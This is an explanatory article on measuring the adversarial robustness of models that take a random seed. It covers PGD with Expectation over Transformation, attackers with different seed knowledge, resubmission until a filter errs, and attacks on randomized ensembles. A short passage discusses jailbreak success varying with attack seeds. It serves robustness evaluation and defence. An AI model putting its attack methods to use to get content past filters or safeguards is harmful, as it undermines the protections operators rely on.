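# Measuring the adversarial robustness of models that take a random seed as input

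## What does it mean to attack a model that takes a random seed?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs on purpose to make it fail. The standard case is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can change the label, and researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Security is one reason to measure how often this happens. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also points out that random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

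Most methods for measuring robustness were developed for deterministic models, which always return the same output for the same input. Some models draw random numbers while they run, so they can give the same image different labels on different runs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) excluded such models from *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. They argued that attacks adapted to randomness were not reliable enough to standardise, and that for these models "even the definition of robust accuracy differs".

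### The deterministic case

The classifier f takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the correct class is y. The attacker may replace x with x + δ, where δ must come from a perturbation set Δ that the evaluator fixes in advance.

For images, Δ usually contains every δ whose size is within a budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value can change by more than ε. RobustBench uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, so each colour value can change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Under either norm, ε has to be small enough that the true label stays the same.

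Robust accuracy is then the fraction of test inputs on which f gives the correct class for every δ in Δ. Computing this exactly is generally infeasible (for such norm balls it is NP-hard even with a single-layer network), so evaluators run attacks instead. They count an input as robust if the attack fails, though some δ the attack missed might still cause an error. Robust accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

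To search for a bad δ the attacker needs something smoother than right or wrong. That is the job of the attack loss L, a number that should grow as the model moves away from the correct answer. The attacker tries to solve

max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y).

The most common loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A common alternative is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the model errs.

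The choice of loss can determine the result. When a model is extremely confident in the correct class, its probability p for that class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack. When the same search procedure used a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the scores, and targeted nine wrong classes in turn, the same model's robust accuracy fell to 41.16%.

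The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a reference attack. It starts at x or at a random point in the allowed region around x. It computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. It moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and if the result has left the allowed region it goes back to the nearest allowed point. Then it repeats. For the ℓ∞ norm the update is

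xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y) ) ),

where xᵗ is the perturbed input after t steps and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. (The procedure climbs the loss; the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.)

On one of their CIFAR-10 models, Mądry and colleagues measured 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. The last three numbers are upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative. Croce and Hein later used a more varied set of attacks on a model from the same work and measured 44.04%.

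If an attack finds a perturbation δ that makes a deterministic model mislabel x + δ, the model gives the same wrong label every time it runs on that input.

### Adding the seed

A model that takes a random seed can be written as A(x, r), where x is the ordinary input and r is the seed. This notation comes from *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). The seed fixes every random choice in one run of the model. In practice r can be a single number, because machine learning software takes most of its randomness from pseudorandom number generators, as *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) points out. These algorithms turn a starting number into a long sequence that looks random, and the same starting number always gives the same sequence. In mathematical accounts, r often stands for the whole sequence of draws.

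If r is fixed at some value r₀, A(x, r₀) is an ordinary function of x, like f, and the perturbation set, attack loss and PGD all carry over unchanged. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, made deterministic versions of three randomised defences this way, by resetting the seed before every prediction. If the system instead draws a fresh r on each run, the model is stochastic. It can be thought of as a large family of deterministic classifiers, one for each seed, with one chosen at random to handle the input on each run.

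Von Oswald and colleagues call a model properly random only if its output changes with the seed r for at least one input x. A model that takes a seed can fail this condition, because training can produce a network whose output does not depend on r.

The randomness can enter at several points. Some classifiers randomly resize, pad or add noise to the image before classifying it. Randomised smoothing, one such method, classifies many noisy copies and returns the majority vote, so r covers the noise in all the copies. Other classifiers have noise inside the network, and *Faults That Fortify* (2026), in its survey of such defences, divides them by whether the noise is in the intermediate features or the parameters. Diffusion-based purification uses a generative model to add noise to the image and remove it before an ordinary classifier labels the result. There r is the full list of noise vectors,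 and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) estimates that it accounts for about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as attack-sized changes to the input do. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can receive the seed as an explicit input, in the form of a vector of random bits attached to its input tokens. When a language model samples its output, it draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution. Here r fixes all of those draws, and the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. For language models, Δ is a set of permitted prompts or edits to a prompt rather than a ball of pixel values.

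### The training seed and the attack's seed

The seed r is used at inference, when the trained model processes an input. Robustness papers also use "seed" for two other things, and the results are easy to confuse because all three are usually reported as a mean and standard deviation "over seeds".

One kind of seed is the training seed, which typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in this seed. Certified robustness, the share of inputs for which software can prove that no adversarial example exists, had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten models, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. An attacker faces only one of these models, and its answers do not change from run to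 run.

The other is the attack's own seed. PGD may start from a random point. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, changes square patches of the image at random positions and keeps the changes that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, ran it ten times against one fixed digit classifier and got a robust accuracy of 87.0% ± 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm and 16.0% ± 1.4 under the ℓ2 norm. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for a newer attack, with a standard deviation in accuracy over three attack seeds of at most 1.2% for any victim model. The effect can be larger for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which varied the attack seed separately from the target model's randomness,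 found differences of up to 20 percentage points between attack seeds in most configurations, though it used only ten prompts, so each one accounts for 10 points.

An attacker can try many seeds for the attack and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did this with their own digit classifier, whose accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one random start and 90.4% with 20 starts per image. Keeping the best start is legitimate here because robust accuracy depends on whether any δ causes an error. Treating the model's seed r the same way would be a mistake. If an evaluator reruns a stochastic model on one perturbed input until it errs, and then records a plain success, that result depends on both the quality of the attack and the chance draw of r.

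### What "the attack succeeded" means for a stochastic model

A toy model illustrates the difference. Let the input be a single number x, and let r be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The model answers correctly whenever x + r lies between −2.5 and 2.5. The original input is x = 0, and the attacker may shift it by at most 1 in either direction.

| Seed r | No shift | Shift of +1 | Shift of −1 |
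|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | correct | correct | wrong |
| −1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 0 | correct | correct | correct |
| 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | wrong | correct |

The model is right on every seed without a shift, and after a shift of +1 it errs only when r = 2. The attack therefore always works if the operator fixes r at 2 and never works if the operator fixes r at 0. When the model draws r afresh on each run, an evaluator who tries the perturbed input once will record "success" or "failure" depending on the draw, but the accurate result to report is a failure probability of 20%.

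The failure probability of a perturbed input x′ is the probability, over the draw of r, that A(x′, r) gives a class other than y. Lucas and colleagues use the complement, the probability of a correct answer. For a deterministic model, the failure probability can only be 0 or 1, so the older definitions could be stated without it.

A total over a test set can hide all of this. Croce and Hein ran their attacks on several randomised defences and reported the mean and standard deviation over five runs. For one defence, they found a robust accuracy of 26.3% with a standard deviation of 0.85 points on 1,000 test images, where the original paper had claimed 52.8%. The small deviation is good evidence that the claim was too high, but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves on single images. Even if an independent coin toss decided whether the model got each of 1,000 images right, its accuracy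 would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points from run to run.

A good δ is also harder to find, because the gradient that PGD follows now depends on r. In the toy model, a step computed with r = 2 pushes x up, while one computed with r = −2 pushes it down. An attack that draws a new seed at every step can switch between these directions and make little progress, which makes the model look more robust than it is. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) warns of such overestimates. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several sampled seeds before each step.

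Even with averaging, the attacker's success rate depends on whether the attacker chooses the shift before or after learning r, as the last two columns of the table show. The shifts of +1 and −1 each have a failure probability of 20%, but on different seeds, and no permitted shift works on both. The best attacker therefore succeeds on two of the five seeds (40% of runs) when choosing the shift after learning r, but on only one (20%) when choosing it before.

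## What does the attacker know about the seed?

In the toy model, the difference between 20% and 40% came from the attacker's knowledge of the seed, so anyone measuring the robustness of a stochastic model has to decide what the attacker knows. Four kinds of attacker come up in practice.

### Four attackers

The single-seed attacker draws one seed, treats the model with that seed as an ordinary deterministic classifier, and runs an attack such as PGD against it. The evaluator then scores the perturbed input on a different seed. This can happen by accident, for example when an evaluator fixes the seed to get repeatable gradients and forgets that the scoring code draws a new one. Liu and Wei call this a transfer attack, the usual name for an attack built on one model and used on another. They found that attacks transfer poorly between seeds with diffusion-based purification. Perturbations built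 for the same images under two different seeds had a mean correlation of only 0.08, and the model still classified 77.4% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The hidden-seed attacker knows the model and the seed distribution, and can run a private copy of the model on as many seeds as the computing budget allows, but must choose an input before the system draws the seed. EOT is the standard attack for this case.

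The known-seed attacker learns the seed r and then builds an input for it. The attack and the test use the same r, so the problem is deterministic.

The fourth attacker sends the same input repeatedly until one run misclassifies it. Lucas and colleagues call this threat the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The resubmission itself needs only the label returned each time, not gradients or optimisation. A group of attackers can share the attempts.

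### The oblivious adversary

The hidden-seed attacker has an older name in the theory of algorithms, the oblivious adversary. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) studies algorithms that must answer each request before seeing the next. For example, an algorithm managing a computer's cache with room for K pages of memory must decide which page to remove when a new one comes in. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's description but must choose all the requests before the algorithm starts. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.

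Oblivious and adaptive adversaries are equally strong against a deterministic algorithm, because an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out all its answers in advance. Against a randomised algorithm, the difference between them can be very large. In the caching results that Ben-David and colleagues cite, the best guarantee for a deterministic algorithm with a cache of K pages is K times the fewest cache misses possible with hindsight. A randomised algorithm facing an oblivious adversary can guarantee 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times that number. For K = 100, these factors are 100 and about 5.2. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that randomness does not help against the strongest type of adaptive adversary, because some deterministic algorithm can match any guarantee that a randomised one achieves.

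Von Oswald and colleagues apply the term "oblivious adversary" to models of the form A(x, r). This adversary knows everything about the model and the seed distribution, but does not know in advance which seed will be drawn. They describe it as a theoretical construct rather than a real opponent, since the aim is a model that does well on any input. The hidden-seed measure is therefore relevant even when nobody is attacking the model.

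The word "oblivious" can mislead because it has two meanings. In algorithm theory, an oblivious adversary knows everything about the defence except the random draw. Security papers, such as *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018), also use the word for an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

### One model with three robust accuracies

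Suppose a model has three equally likely seeds and classifies an image correctly on all of them. Only two of the permitted perturbations cause errors. Perturbation a makes the model misclassify the image on seed 1 only, and perturbation b does so on seeds 2 and 3.

| Attacker | Perturbation chosen | Share of runs that fail | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-seed, attack built on seed 1 | a | 1/3 | 67% |
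| Hidden-seed | b | 2/3 | 33% |
| Known-seed | a on seed 1, b on seeds 2 and 3 | all | 0% |

The 33% and the 0% are both correct, but for different attackers. The 67% comes from a weak attack. An attacker who can run the model on one seed can usually run it on several, and would then find b.

The 67% also depends on which seed the attacker happened to draw. A single-seed attacker who drew seed 2 or 3 would have chosen b and brought the robust accuracy down to 33%, so two evaluators following the same procedure could publish very different figures for this image. Over a large test set this variation averages out, but the attack still overestimates robustness. If every image behaved like this one, the single-seed attack would fool the model on 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9 of runs, giving a robust accuracy of 44% when the correct figure for a hidden seed is 33%.

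A small coding error can push the figure the other way. An evaluator who builds the attack on seed 1 and also scores it on seed 1 will record a failure every time, which is the result for an attacker who knows the seed.

### Why the attackers rank in this order

The ranking in the example holds for every model. Write L(x′, r) for the attack loss when the model runs on the perturbed input x′ with seed r, and let "max over x′" range over all permitted inputs. Let s be the seed on which the single-seed attacker builds the attack, and x̂ₛ the resulting input. The seed r used for scoring is a separate, independent draw from the same distribution. Then

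Eₛ Eᵣ[ L(x̂ₛ, r) ] ≤ max over x′ of Eᵣ[ L(x′, r) ] ≤ Eᵣ[ max over x′ of L(x′, r) ].

The left side is the average loss from the single-seed attack, the middle is the best a hidden-seed attacker can do, and the right side is the best a known-seed attacker can do.

To prove the first inequality, we fix s. The input x̂ₛ is then a single permitted input that does not depend on r, so its expected loss over r cannot exceed the largest expected loss of any permitted input. This is true for every s, so it is also true on average over s.

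For the second, let x* be the input with the largest expected loss. On any particular seed r, L(x*, r) is at most the largest loss that any permitted input reaches on that seed. Averaging both sides over r gives the result. (If no input attains the maximum, the same argument works with inputs that come arbitrarily close to it.)

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the failure probability, and the three terms in the example are 5/9, 2/3 and 1. The second and third terms are equal only if a single input is the worst one on practically every seed. In that case, knowing the seed does not help the attacker.

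The proof of the first inequality also holds for attacks built on any number of seeds, provided the attacker finishes before the system draws the test seed. Every such attack, including EOT, therefore gives a robust accuracy that is on average at least as high as the true hidden-seed value.

The second inequality compares ideal attackers, and a real attack may miss the maximum. If an attack does no better when given the seed, it is probably faulty. For any defence that is supposed to work because of its randomness, Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which the evaluator fixes the randomness to one value and repairs the attack if it still fails. The known-seed attacker is useful for finding such faults even where no real attacker could learn the seed.

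### The order of "max" and "E"

The middle and right-hand terms contain the same symbols in a different order, and the order corresponds to who moves first. In Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, the error of a randomised classifier under attack is

E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of [ E over r of L(x′, r) ] ],

with the notation adapted to seeds. From left to right this is the sequence of events: an image arrives, the attacker chooses a perturbed version of it, and the system draws the seed. For a known-seed attacker the last two steps change places. The average over images stays outside the max in both cases, because every attacker sees the image before altering it.

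Meunier and colleagues illustrate the effect with points on a line, which the attacker may move by at most 1. Half of the probability lies at 0, in one class, and the other half is split between −1 and +1, in the other class. The attacker can make either of two classifiers misclassify every point if that classifier is used alone. If a fair coin decides which classifier runs, the attacker has to move the point at 0 left or right before the toss, and each direction fools only one classifier. The attacker can still get the points at −1 and +1 misclassified whichever classifier runs. The overall error falls from 100% to 75%, and it would return to 100% if the attacker could see the result of the toss before moving the points.

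Randomizing the attack as well does not help the attacker. When the seed distribution is fixed, choosing at random among several perturbed inputs gives an average of their expected losses, which cannot exceed the largest one.

The designer also moves, by choosing the distribution of classifiers. Meunier and colleagues proved that the best achievable result is the same whether the designer or the attacker commits first, as long as both may randomise. But the result can depend on whether the attacker moves before or after the draw, as the difference between the 75% and the 100% shows.

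### What "white-box" leaves open

Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as "white-box" (complete knowledge of the model and its parameters) or "black-box" (no knowledge of the model's internals, though the attacker may be able to query it). Neither term specifies whether the attacker knows the seed. The seed is not a model parameter, and if the system draws a new seed for each run, that seed does not yet exist when the attacker prepares the attack.

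Carlini and colleagues require a white-box attacker to have full knowledge of the system, but they let the defender keep a small secret, much as cryptographers publish the algorithm and hide the key. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can subtract the output the model should have given and recover the vector. In their checklist, they ask authors to state what they assume the attacker knows about the randomness.

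Sharad and colleagues state their assumptions as a formal game. The white-box attacker knows the weights and every detail of the defence, but not the seed, because the classifier samples fresh randomness when it runs. This is a hidden-seed attacker. The attacker may submit only once per starting image, which rules out resubmission. Sharad and colleagues argue that an attacker could otherwise inflate the success rate by submitting trivially modified versions of one adversarial sample. The hidden seed gave limited protection in their experiments. Attacks adapted to the defence, using EOT among other methods, defeated all three of the randomised defences they tested, although the attacks needed more iterations or larger perturbations when the defence used more randomness.

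*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses different terms again, calling the hidden-seed setting "White-box" and the known-seed setting "Deterministic White-box". It also considers attackers who know only part of the seed. In some versions of purification, the steps that remove noise also draw random noise, so an attacker might know the draws from the adding phase but not the removal phase, or the reverse. If the removal phase is deterministic, the noise from the adding phase is the whole seed. Otherwise, a large part of the seed remains hidden from an attacker who knows only that noise. Liu and colleagues found that a model with a random removal phase lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the noise from both phases.

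A results table headed "white-box robust accuracy" could therefore show either 33% or 0% for the three-seed model. To tell which accuracy was measured, a reader has to check when in the procedure the test seed is drawn.

### Which attacker fits which system

If a server draws a new, unpredictable seed after it receives each input and never reveals the seed, the hidden-seed attacker is the realistic one. Liu and colleagues note that the known-seed setting is realistic if the attacker knows the seed or the starting state of the pseudorandom generator. For example, if a program always starts its generator from a constant in its public code, an attacker who can count the calls can compute the next draw.

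Sometimes the operator makes the classifier deterministic by fixing its randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes doing this by drawing several random seeds in advance and returning the classifier's majority vote over those same seeds for every input. If the seeds are part of the released model, an attacker can read them along with the weights and becomes a known-seed attacker. Keeping them secret on a server gives only limited protection, because every query tests the same deterministic function. An attacker can try candidate inputs, keep the ones that bring the model closer to an error, and succeed without recovering the seeds.

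Some image generators and language-model services let the user set the seed. An attacker who can do this is stronger than one who only knows the seed, because they can choose the seed and the input together and need only one pair that makes the model fail. In the toy model, an attacker who can set r = 2 and shift the input by +1 succeeds on every run, compared with 40% for the known-seed attacker.

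Lucas and colleagues consider resubmission realistic when queries take little effort and carry little risk, and a single success is valuable. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter may be in that position, unless their account is locked after one rejected attempt. The inequality above covers one run per input, so it does not bound the success rate of an attacker who resubmits. In the toy model, submitting the +1 shift three times has a 49% chance of producing at least one error, compared with 40% for the known-seed attacker on a single run.

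Resubmitting the same input only works if the seed changes between attempts. An operator can stop this completely by fixing the seed, but the attacker then has a deterministic model to search.

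## What should the attack maximise?

A hidden-seed attacker wants the permitted input on which the model is most likely to fail. As in the deterministic case, PGD needs a smoother loss to maximise, because the gradient of the 0-1 loss is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker also has to decide how to average the smoother loss over seeds.

### The expected attack loss

The expected attack loss of a perturbed input x′ is

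J(x′) = Eᵣ[ L(x′, r) ],

where L(x′, r) is again the attack loss on seed r. J stands in for the real goal. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) defines the attacker's aim as the largest expected error, and treats PGD on an expected cross-entropy as one way of approaching it.

If the model has only a few possible seeds, the attacker can run all of them and compute J exactly. Otherwise the attacker draws m seeds and uses the estimate

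Ĵₘ(x′) = (1/m) · [ L(x′, r₁) + … + L(x′, rₘ) ].

If the input is chosen before the seeds are drawn, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many draws. Its variance is then σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the loss across seeds, so using four times as many seeds halves the typical error. If the attacker used the same m seeds to choose x′, the estimate tends to be too high.

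### The EOT identity

PGD needs the gradient of J. EOT gets it from the identity

∇ Eᵣ[ L(x′, r) ] = Eᵣ[ ∇L(x′, r) ],

with both gradients taken with respect to x′. With finitely many seeds, J is a weighted sum of ordinary functions, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With continuous noise the expectation is an integral and the argument needs one more step. A derivative is the limit of (L(x′ + hu, r) − L(x′, r))/h as h shrinks to zero, for a direction u. For any fixed h, the average of this quotient over seeds equals the quotient of the averages. What remains is to move the limit inside the average.

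This is allowed under three conditions. The seed distribution must not depend on x′. For almost every seed, L must be differentiable at x′. And near x′, the loss on seed r must change by at most K(r) times the change in the input, where K(r) has a finite average. The average of m sampled gradients is then an unbiased estimate of ∇J.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to randomised defences and stated the identity without conditions. Omitting them is usually harmless for a classifier with smooth noise, but the conditions can fail. Suppose a model errs whenever x + r is above 2.5, with r drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the failure probability is 6.7%, and it rises at a rate of about 0.13 per unit of x. But the gradient of the right-or-wrong loss is zero for almost every seed, so averaging the gradients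 over any number of seeds gives zero. The loss jumps at the boundary, which violates the third condition.

Image transformations that round numbers, such as JPEG compression, cause the same problem. Attackers then replace the missing gradient with an approximation, and a poor one can make the attack much weaker. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested this on BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image. They used a version with only differentiable transformations, so that exact gradients were available. Accuracy under attack was 26.06% with exact gradients, 41.25% when the gradient calculation ignored the transformations, and 65.28% when small neural networks approximated them. All three attacks averaged over seeds, so averaging did not make up for bad per-seed gradients.

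### PGD with EOT, step by step

1. Start at a random permitted point near the original image.
2. Draw m new seeds.
3. Run the model on the current input xᵗ once with each seed, and compute the gradient of each loss with respect to xᵗ.
4. Average the m gradients to get gᵗ.
5. Take the usual PGD step, using gᵗ as the gradient: xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ) ).
6. Go back to step 2 until the attack has taken T steps.

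The attack uses m × T gradient evaluations per image. *TARO* (2026) evaluates a diffusion-based purifier using 20 steps with 20 seeds per step, for a total of 400 gradient evaluations per image.

Athalye and colleagues draw new samples at each step, which is the standard method. If an attacker keeps the same m seeds throughout, PGD maximises Ĵₘ for those particular seeds and can find an input that works on them but on few others. Redrawing the seeds makes individual steps noisier, but the input has to do well on m × T seeds over the whole attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) similarly samples random resizings and crops at each iteration to avoid fitting one configuration.

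The design of an attack can greatly change the accuracy measured for a randomised classifier. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier that randomly resized and padded each image from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The classifier's designers had averaged its predictions over 21 fixed resize-and-pad patterns and attacked that average as a deterministic model. The classifier kept 36% accuracy under their attack with ε = 2/255. Uesato and colleagues took gradient steps on the expected margin loss, drawing one new pattern per step, and accuracy fell to 1%.

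They suggested that the older attack may have overfitted to its 21 patterns. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the older attack also averaged predictions, while the new one averaged losses. But the conclusion about the defence is secure, because Athalye and colleagues separately reduced its accuracy to 0% with EOT, though at a larger ε of about 8/255.

One seed per step was enough for Uesato and colleagues, who normally replaced the plain PGD update with Adam. Adam is an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients, so it can average over seeds across steps. Plain PGD keeps no such average, and taking the sign of the gradient in step 5 makes this worse. Suppose that raising one pixel value changes the loss at a rate of +10 on one seed in five and −1 on the other four. The average rate is +1.2, so the pixel value should go up. An attacker who takes the sign of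 a single-seed gradient moves it down 80% of the time. With five seeds per step, the average is positive whenever at least one draw is +10, so the attacker moves the pixel value up 67% of the time. Taking the sign biases the step in both cases, even though the averaged gradient is unbiased.

The averaging therefore has to happen inside the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues against running n separate attacks on a stochastic defence and averaging the results, because n failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness and the queries are better used to stabilise one gradient. The gain from averaging depends on how much the gradients differ between seeds. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 to 20 seeds per step lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points at ε = 8/255, whereas *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports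 that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD on a randomised model. Liu and Wei object that even EOT is still a transfer attack, because the test seed is new.

### The average of the losses and the loss of the average

Let p(x′, r) be the probability that the model gives to the correct class on seed r. With cross-entropy, there are two natural ways to average:

- the average of the losses, Eᵣ[ −log p(x′, r) ];
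- the loss of the average, −log Eᵣ[ p(x′, r) ].

Papers use the name "EOT" for both objectives. Athalye and colleagues wrote their identity for the classifier's output and did not say whether to apply the loss before or after averaging. Sitawarin and colleagues take EOT to mean the average of the losses. In *Stochastic Security* (2020), the "EOT attack" averages the logits (the classifier's raw scores before conversion to probabilities), computes the loss on that average, and follows its gradient. A paper that reports "PGD with EOT" without a formula has therefore not fully specified its attack.

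The right choice depends on how the model reaches its answer. If it runs once and returns the result, the attack should maximise the average of the per-seed losses, because the model's failure probability is also an average over seeds. If it runs many times and averages the outputs before choosing a class, the attack should maximise the loss of the averaged output. *Stochastic Security* studies a model that averages logits, and its attack averages them in the same way.

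The average of the losses and the loss of the average output are the two ends of a range. A model that averages the outputs of k runs is still stochastic, with a seed made up of k independent draws. Its expected attack loss is the loss of the mean output of k draws, averaged over all such sets of draws. This equals the average of the losses when k = 1 and approaches the loss of the average output as k grows.

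Against a voting model, the attacker should maximise the vote share of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. With more than two classes, this can favour a different perturbation from maximising the error rate. Suppose one perturbation makes the model err on 60% of seeds, with the errors split evenly among three wrong classes. The correct class still wins the vote, by 40% to 20%. A second perturbation causes errors on only 55% of seeds, but always with the same wrong label, so that label wins by 55% to 45%. Votes have no useful gradient, so in practice the attacker replaces them with probabilities.

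### Two seeds and two classes

Cross-entropy can rank perturbations wrongly even when the average is in the right place. For example, a model might have two classes and two equally likely seeds, and err on a seed when the correct class gets a probability below 0.5.

| Perturbation | p on seed 1 | p on seed 2 | Seeds fooled | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.36 | 0.79 |
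| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| c | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the model answers once, b is a better attack than a because it makes the model fail 100% of the time rather than 50%. But the average of the losses is higher for a, because −log p has no upper limit and one very small probability can outweigh everything else. The loss of the average ranks b first, but it doesn't always rank attacks correctly, since c also fools both seeds and both measures rank it below a.

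If the model averages its probabilities over the two seeds, all three perturbations succeed. They reduce the average to 0.455, 0.30 and 0.49, and the loss computed on the average correctly ranks them by how far they reduce it.

An attack on the average of the losses can direct most of its effort at seeds where it has already succeeded, because those seeds can dominate the gradient. Suppose each probability is a logistic function of a single score. At a, the average of the losses is about ten times as sensitive to the score on seed 1, which the model already gets wrong, as to the score on seed 2. The loss of the average is instead about nine times as sensitive to the score on seed 2 as to the score on seed 1.

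One fix is to cap each seed's loss at log 2 ≈ 0.69, the value at which a two-class model changes its answer. The average for a then drops to 0.40, while the averages for b and c are both 0.69. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) argues similarly for summing losses that stop changing once a classifier is wrong. If the attacker instead averages the classifiers into one model, a classifier that is already wrong still contributes to the gradient and pulls the search away from better regions.

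Even with the cap, a perturbation with a probability of 0.51 on both seeds scores 0.67 and ranks above a, though it doesn't fool the model on either seed. The attacker needs a smooth loss to find a direction, but it is safer to compare finished candidates by the model's failure rate on seeds that weren't used to build them.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, appears to favour the average of the losses more strongly. It compared the two objectives for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one specific wrong label, and the average of the losses did better for a given number of iterations. The report justifies this with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the losses is never below the loss of the average. A targeted attacker minimises the loss for the chosen label, so lowering this upper bound guarantees a low loss of the average.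 An attacker who wants any error instead maximises the loss for the correct label, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss of the average. In the table, for example, perturbation a has the highest bound, 2.36, but a lower loss of the average than b.

### Randomised ensembles

The same kind of misranking occurs in real networks. A randomised ensemble contains a few trained classifiers and picks one at random for each run. The attacker can compute the expected loss exactly, so a failed attack cannot be due to sampling noise.

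*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) attacked an ensemble of two CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255. PGD on the expected cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 61.10%, while the paper's own attack, ARC, lowered it to 40.71%. A single network trained on adversarial examples had 45.66% under PGD. Compared with that figure, the ensemble appeared 15 points more robust when attacked with PGD and 5 points less robust when attacked with ARC. Restarting PGD ten times and keeping the input with the highest expected loss did not strengthen the attack. Robust accuracy was 62.95%, compared with 62.80% for one random start. The restarts found inputs with a higher expected loss, but those inputs fooled the ensemble no more often.

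Dbouk and Shanbhag explain this with linear classifiers, for which the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted average of the individual gradients. PGD then behaves as if it were attacking a single averaged classifier, which may not be in the ensemble. For example, let one classifier be correct when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₂ > 0, and start from the point (0.9, 0.9) with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Reducing either coordinate by 1 fools one classifier. Because of the symmetry, PGD from that point moves along the diagonal to about (0.19, 0.19), where both classifiers are still correct. If each classifier uses its coordinate as a logistic score, the expected cross-entropy is 0.60 there and 0.54 at the points that fool one classifier. So the perturbation that maximises the expected loss never succeeds, while another permitted one succeeds half the time. Capping the losses would not fix this case,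 since neither classifier's loss has reached its cap on the diagonal.

ARC avoids the problem by going through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one, it estimates the direction of the nearest decision boundary and steps far enough to cross it if the budget allows. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. For linear two-class classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if every classifier is correct on the original input and some permitted perturbation fools at least one of them, ARC will find such a perturbation. They also proved that PGD on the expected loss has no such guarantee.

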